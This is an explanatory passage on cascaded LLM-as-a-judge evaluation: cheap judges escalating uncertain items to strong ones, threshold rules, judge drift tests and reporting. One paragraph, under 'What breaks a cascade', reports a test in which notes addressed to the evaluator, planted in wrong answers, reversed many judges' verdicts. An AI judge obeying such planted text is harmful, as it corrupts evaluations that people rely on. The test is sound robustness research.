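Whether 92.5% is good depends on how the strong judge would have done on the answers it never saw. If *e* is the share of answers escalated, the cascade's accuracy minus the strong judge's own accuracy is

$$(1-e)\,(a_{\text{cheap}} - a_{\text{strong}})$$

where both accuracies are for the answers that the cheap judge keeps. If the strong judge would also have been right on 95% of those, the cascade loses nothing. If it would have been right on 97%, the cascade loses 1.5 points.

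CascadedEval, an early cascade by Huang and colleagues, first graded items with fine-tuned judges from 2023. It measured each judge's confidence by entropy, which is low when a judge puts nearly all its probability on a few possible next tokens. It subtracted the entropy of the model each judge was built from, to isolate the confidence that came from fine-tuning. GPT-4 then regraded the least confident half of the items.

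Across four tests, JudgeLM's average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 77.5%, compared with 78.9% for GPT-4 alone. Sending GPT-4 a random half would have given about 74.3%, so using the confidence measure to choose which half helped. Huang and colleagues describe the result as on par with GPT-4 at half the API cost, although average accuracy was 1.4 points lower.

### JEV as the first judge

JEV, a service that the company TypeSafe introduced in September 2026, takes a text and a question with a fixed set of answers, and returns a probability for each answer without an explanation. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared it with 16 other judges. JEV cost $0.044 per 1,000 judgments, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost $12.18. The table shows how often each was right.

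| Task | JEV | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preferences (RewardBench) | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| Checking answers against supplied evidence | 87.3% | 88.4% |
| Hard questions without a reference (JudgeBench) | 78.6% | 93.1% |
| Logic puzzles, from several tests | 68.4% | 95.9% |
| Pairs whose wrong answer is more elaborate | 76.6% | 90.1% |

JEV did about as well as the other judge when the correct verdict was evident from the text, but worse when reaching it took reasoning. It trailed by 7 points on expert knowledge, 13 on code and 14 on mathematics. The difference was clearest in code, where both judges were almost perfect when a bug was visible in the text, but JEV trailed by 21 points when the judge had to trace what a program did.

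Faulty labels don't explain the gap on JudgeBench. A member of the research team reviewed the 69 disputed items without seeing the labels or the judges' verdicts, and agreed with GPT-6 on 57 and with JEV on one.

*Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) found a similar pattern in a multilingual evaluation. JEV predicted human preferences slightly better than GPT-6.1 (74.6% versus 72.0%) but was 6.5 points worse at checking whether answers were correct. Grading all 43,484 samples cost $2.64 with JEV and $97.45 with GPT-6.1.

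In the cascade, JEV judged each pair in both orders, and its confidence was the average probability it gave the preferred answer across the two orders. The first two rows of the next table combine verdicts the researchers had already collected, using a threshold of 0.9 chosen in advance. The last two rows come from a live test on new material. PPE is a set of pairs from knowledge, mathematics, coding and instruction-following tests with checkable answers.

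| Pairs | JEV alone | Cascade | GPT-6 alone | Escalated | Cost compared with GPT-6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 25% | 27% |
| JudgeBench, answers by GPT-4o (270) | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 65% | 67% |
| PPE (400) | 78.2% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 68% | 69% |
| JudgeBench, answers by Claude (170) | 70.9% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 89% | 91% |

The cascade beat GPT-6 or came within a point of it every time, but it saved little on hard questions. It beat GPT-6 on RewardBench because the two judges misjudged different pairs and JEV's confidence was usually low when it was wrong. GPT-6 is also an expensive baseline. GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly more accurate over the main tests at half the price, so switching to it would save a good deal without any cascade.

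JEV is a closed service of undisclosed size, so its users can't keep a copy. Open models of the same kind appeared within weeks, and Li, Miao and colleagues report that the best of 21 matched JEV's accuracy. They also tried older open judges as the first stage. With the 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, and the gap between two rewards as the measure of confidence, the cascade scored 2.8 points higher than GPT-6 on RewardBench but 6.7 points lower on JudgeBench.

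Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested 14 such decision models and used Claude Opus 5.5 as the strong judge. On LLMBar, a cascade matched Opus's accuracy of 91.7% while escalating 17% of the pairs. On JudgeBench, the best cascade escalated 60% of the pairs and reached 92.3%, below Opus's 94.4%.

Subramanian also combined cheap and strong models by having GPT-5.6 write one reference answer per question, which the decision models used to check each response. Eleven of the 14 decision models then scored between 90.3% and 93.4% on JudgeBench, about as well as GPT-5.6 did when it reasoned before judging. This method saves the most money when many responses share a question. Picking the best of 16 responses cost $0.005 with JEV and a reference, compared with $0.083 for GPT-5.6 with reasoning. References help less when a question has no single right answer. On RewardBench 2, which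 includes many such questions, JEV scored 75.4% with a reference and 81.7% when it chose among the responses without one.

### Choosing the threshold

The right threshold depends on the material. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, staying within half a point of GPT-6 required escalating none of the cases in RewardBench, 11% in HaluEval and 90% in JudgeBench. To set the threshold, a user therefore needs some labelled examples from the actual job, graded by both judges.

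For each example *i*, let $d_i$ be 1 if only the cascade is right, −1 if only the strong judge is right, and 0 otherwise. The average $\bar d$ is the accuracy that the cascade gains or loses. A simple rule picks the lowest threshold that loses no more than 2 points. A more cautious rule allows for the small number of examples:

$$\bar d - 1.645\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n} \ge -0.02$$

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the $d_i$ and *n* is the number of examples. On 100 PPE pairs, a threshold of 0.9 lost exactly 2 points, which satisfied the simple rule. But it failed the cautious rule, whose left side came to −0.043, so Li, Miao and colleagues used 0.95, which lost no points on the same pairs.

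The extra caution made losses of more than 2 points much less common. The researchers repeatedly drew small sets of examples, used them to choose thresholds, and tested those thresholds on the rest. The simple rule led to such a loss in 40% to 50% of draws. The cautious rule did so in about 5% with 96 examples, and in 0.6% when each benchmark had its own threshold.

### What breaks a cascade

A cascade can't correct an error that the small judge makes confidently, because only low-confidence pairs go to the large judge. When JEV's confidence was at least 0.9, it was wrong on 1.5% of pairs where the better answer was the more elaborate one, and on 7.9% of pairs where the wrong answer was more elaborate. A stricter threshold can catch more of these errors, but only by sending most pairs to the large judge.

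On some tasks, no confidence threshold helps. When JEV judged whether general responses contained invented facts, without any evidence to check them against, it agreed with human labels 53.5% of the time at an average confidence of 0.91. Its confidence was no higher when it was right than when it was wrong. GPT-5.4 agreed with the labels only slightly more often, at 56.0%, so escalating to it wouldn't have helped much.

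An answer can also contain text meant to sway the judge. Subramanian tested this by inserting a note addressed to the evaluator into the wrong answer in each pair. The note reversed at most 4.7% of correct verdicts for five decision models, but 17% to 49% for the other nine, including 23% for JEV. If the small judge gives a reversed verdict with high confidence, the cascade will keep it.

Escalation also fails when both judges make the same mistake, much as repeated votes fail when their errors are correlated. GPT-6 was wrong on 15 of the 75 JudgeBench pairs that JEV got wrong. The overlap can be much larger with cheaper judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), cited by Li, Miao and colleagues, found that three low-priced language models repeated nearly all of JEV's most confident errors.

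Drift in the strong judge is harder to notice because most verdicts stay the same. If its accuracy on escalated items fell from 85% to 65% in the earlier example, the cascade's overall accuracy would fall only from 92.5% to 87.5%. A change in severity can also distort comparisons between systems. If the cheap judge escalates 20% of system A's answers and 60% of system B's, and an update makes the strong judge one point stricter, A's average falls by 0.2 and B's by 0.6. B then seems to have got worse relative to A, although neither system has changed.

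A cascade's scores can drift even when the small judge is fixed, because the strong judge can change. A user who needs stable scores can choose a large open model as the strong judge and keep using the same weights for both judges. Otherwise, the user has to test the strong judge for drift.

### Withhold, rescore or recalibrate

The usual test for drift is to have the old and new judges score the same anchor set. In a cascade, each judge should score every anchor, because under normal routing the strong judge would score only the escalated ones.

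*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (October 2026) proposes a test of about 200 calls to run before a new judge goes into use. Zhang and Yang used 48 research proposals as anchors: 12 known to be sound, 12 known to be flawed and 24 ordinary ones. Whoever runs the test asks three questions in order and stops at the first warning sign.

| Question | Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Can the new judge still tell outputs apart? | Over half the scores are the same, or sound and flawed anchors differ by less than 0.30 SD | Withhold the new judge |
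| Has the order of the outputs changed? | Kendall's tau between the judges is lower than between two runs of either one | Rescore the old outputs, or keep the old judge |
| Has only the severity changed? | Over 10% of outputs move across the pass mark | Recalibrate the scores |

The first question needs both warning signs. Mistral Small 3.2 unmistakably gave almost everything the same score, but when Zhang and Yang resampled the anchors, its gap between sound and flawed proposals was below 0.30 SD only 51% of the time. The gap alone would therefore have missed the problem about half the time.

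The paper applies the second rule less strictly than it is written. On the larger sets of proposals, tau fell below both rerun values for all three open upgrades, so the rule would require rescoring each time, but the paper treats Qwen's upgrade as mainly a change in severity and uses it to test recalibration. A user who needs reliable rankings should probably follow the rule as written.

Recalibration means fitting a rule on the anchors that converts one judge's scores into the other's. The rule that Zhang and Yang used for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 can stretch or shift the scale but never reverses the order of two scores, so it can't change which proposals rank highest. The anchor test correctly identified GPT-5.5 as a working judge with a different severity. On 220 other proposals, the two versions gave conflicting pass-or-fail verdicts 33% of the time before recalibration and 19% after.

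Converting old scores to predict a new judge's scores can fail completely when the new judge prefers different outputs. After the Gemma upgrade, every conversion rule the researchers tried predicted the new scores less accurately than the unconverted old scores did. For both Qwen and Gemma, even a straight-line rule fitted to all 220 proposals explained less than 8% of the variation in how far individual scores moved.

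Results on the anchors can be misleading. Gemma 4 looked 0.30 SD stricter than Gemma 3 on the 48 anchors but only 0.11 SD stricter on the larger set. Zhang and Yang chose their thresholds after seeing much of their data, and the thresholds have since been tested on only two pairs of closed judges. They suggest using at least 24 anchors for a healthy judge and running a larger check when a result is close to a threshold.

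### Monitoring with 20 essays

A user who only wants to know whether a judge's severity has changed needs fewer calls and no human grades. Sunkavalli tested a monitor that scores the same essays with both versions of a judge and averages the differences in score. Using the same essays removes the variation in quality between essays. If the differences have a standard deviation of 50 points, their average over 20 essays has a standard error of about 11 points, which is small enough to detect a shift of 45 points but not one of 19. With 100 essays, the standard error falls to 5 points.

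The results fit this calculation. With 20 essays, the monitor had at least an 86% chance of detecting four of the five version changes in the study. Detecting the smallest change, Claude Opus's shift of 19 points out of 1,000, required about 100 essays. When nothing had changed, the monitor gave a false alarm about 5% of the time. Monitoring agreement with human grades was less sensitive. With 20 essays, it had a 77% chance of detecting Claude Sonnet's shift of 133 points, and it couldn't show whether the judge had become stricter or more lenient.

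Correcting the scores requires human grades, but most of the benefit came from the first 10 graded essays. Averaged over the judges, the typical error was 191 points without correction, 167 after a correction based on 10 essays, and 160 after one based on 100. A large error remained because the judges still disagreed with people about individual essays.

Correcting Nova Lite's average severity with 100 graded essays reduced the share of essays it wrongly failed from 56% to 10%, but raised the share it wrongly passed from 1% to 16%. About a quarter of the students would still have received the wrong pass-or-fail result.

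The correction worked much better for comparing averages over time. Correcting Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 with 100 graded essays each reduced the false 133-point decline between them to 0.1 points on average, and to within 13 points in 95% of trials.

### Telling a changed judge from a changed system

Li's anchor check responds only to changes in the judge. It runs alongside a monitor of the product, which scores all new outputs with a cheap judge and a sample of them with a strong one.

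Ordinary statistical tests raise many false alarms when they are repeated constantly, because each check is another chance to mistake random variation for a real change. When Li ran a common test at the 5% level after every new score, it raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams where nothing had changed.

Li's method avoids this by treating the test as a series of bets that the judge has changed. Let $g_i$ be the gap between the judge's score and the human grade on the *i*th anchor, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and let $q_0$ be its average before monitoring began. To test whether the judge has become harsher, the method starts with one unit of money, whose value after *n* anchors is

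$$W_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1 + \lambda_i\,(q_0 - g_i)\big)$$

The size of each bet, $\lambda_i$, depends only on earlier scores. If the judge hasn't changed, each factor averages 1, so the bets make no profit on average. The chance that the money ever reaches 40 units is then at most 1 in 40, however often someone checks. A second series of bets tests whether the judge has become more lenient. With one rubric and an alarm at 40 units in either series, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

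If the judge becomes harsher by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the rescaled gap falls by 0.05. With $\lambda = 1$, each anchor then multiplies the money by 1.05, and the alarm goes off after 76 anchors. Real gaps vary from one anchor to the next, so the delay varies too.

A stricter judge also lowers the scores of new outputs, so the product's monitor may raise the alarm first. Li's rule therefore waits for a set number of further outputs before attributing the drop to the product. If the anchors raise an alarm in that time, it attributes the drop to the judge. In one experiment, a stricter prompt affected both monitors, and with a wait of 300 outputs the rule correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs. In a second experiment with summaries, where the prompt had a larger effect, it did so in all 240 runs.

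If the judge and the product change at about the same time, the rule flags only the judge, so the user has to correct the judge and then check the product again. The whole system cost about 64% as much as grading every output with the strong judge, or 21% in a less sensitive version.

### What a report should record

Other people can repeat an evaluation only if they know exactly how the judge was set up. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source program that saves this information automatically. For each run, it stores the command, the judge, the prompt, whether the judge saw the answers in both orders, how much text the program cut from long answers, the software versions and every verdict.

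JudgeArena also makes it easy to use an open judge. In its developers' test on English votes from LMArena, the successor to Chatbot Arena, the open Gemma 4 31B matched the closed Gemini 3.1 Flash's kappa of 0.17 at about half the cost. This is low, but the developers reached only about 0.2 when they labelled 200 examples themselves. They warn that scores from different versions of JudgeArena may not be comparable, and that keeping records does not make it possible to rerun a closed judge after its company changes it.

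A report on a cascade has to cover both judges.

| What to record | Why others need it |
|---|---|
| The exact version and host of each judge, with dates | The same name can refer to different models |
| The prompts, rubric and order of the answers | Small changes in wording can shift the scores |
| The confidence measure, the threshold and the examples used to choose it | These decide which judge grades each item |
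| Every verdict, with the judge that gave it | Others can replace one judge's verdicts and keep the rest |
| Anchor scores from before and after the evaluation | They show whether a judge changed along the way |

With the individual verdicts, readers can also estimate how much of a result came from the judge. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, do this with a generalised linear model, which estimates the effects of the grader and of the system being graded together. For a person and an automated grader who both score answers from systems A and B, it can take the form

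$$\phi = \beta_0 + \beta_1 G + \beta_2 M + \beta_3 GM$$

where *G* is 1 for the automated grader and −1 for the person, and *M* is 1 for system A and −1 for system B. The model converts $\phi$ into a probability for each possible score. $\beta_1$ then measures the difference in severity between the graders, $\beta_2$ measures the difference in quality between the systems, and $\beta_3$ shows whether the automated grader favours one system more than the person does.

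In the paper's example, a researcher wants to know which of two systems answers questions better and whether an automated grader can be trusted to score them. A single analysis shows that the grader is stricter than the researcher and that system A is better. It also gives a range of plausible values for each effect, which matters when there are few human grades. The data are simulated, so the example shows how the method works but not how well it fits real judges. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* explains that the approach also works for pass-or-fail verdicts and counts of mistakes.

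The model could also measure drift if a user entered the old and new versions of a judge as two graders of the same anchors. $\beta_1$ would then be the change in severity. A single number can't describe an upgrade like Gemma's, which lowered scores for weak proposals and raised them for strong ones. To capture that pattern, the user would also need a term that lets the difference between versions vary by anchor. The paper includes such a term for graders who disagree about particular items. Fitting it requires individual scores, so a report that gives only averages isn't enough.
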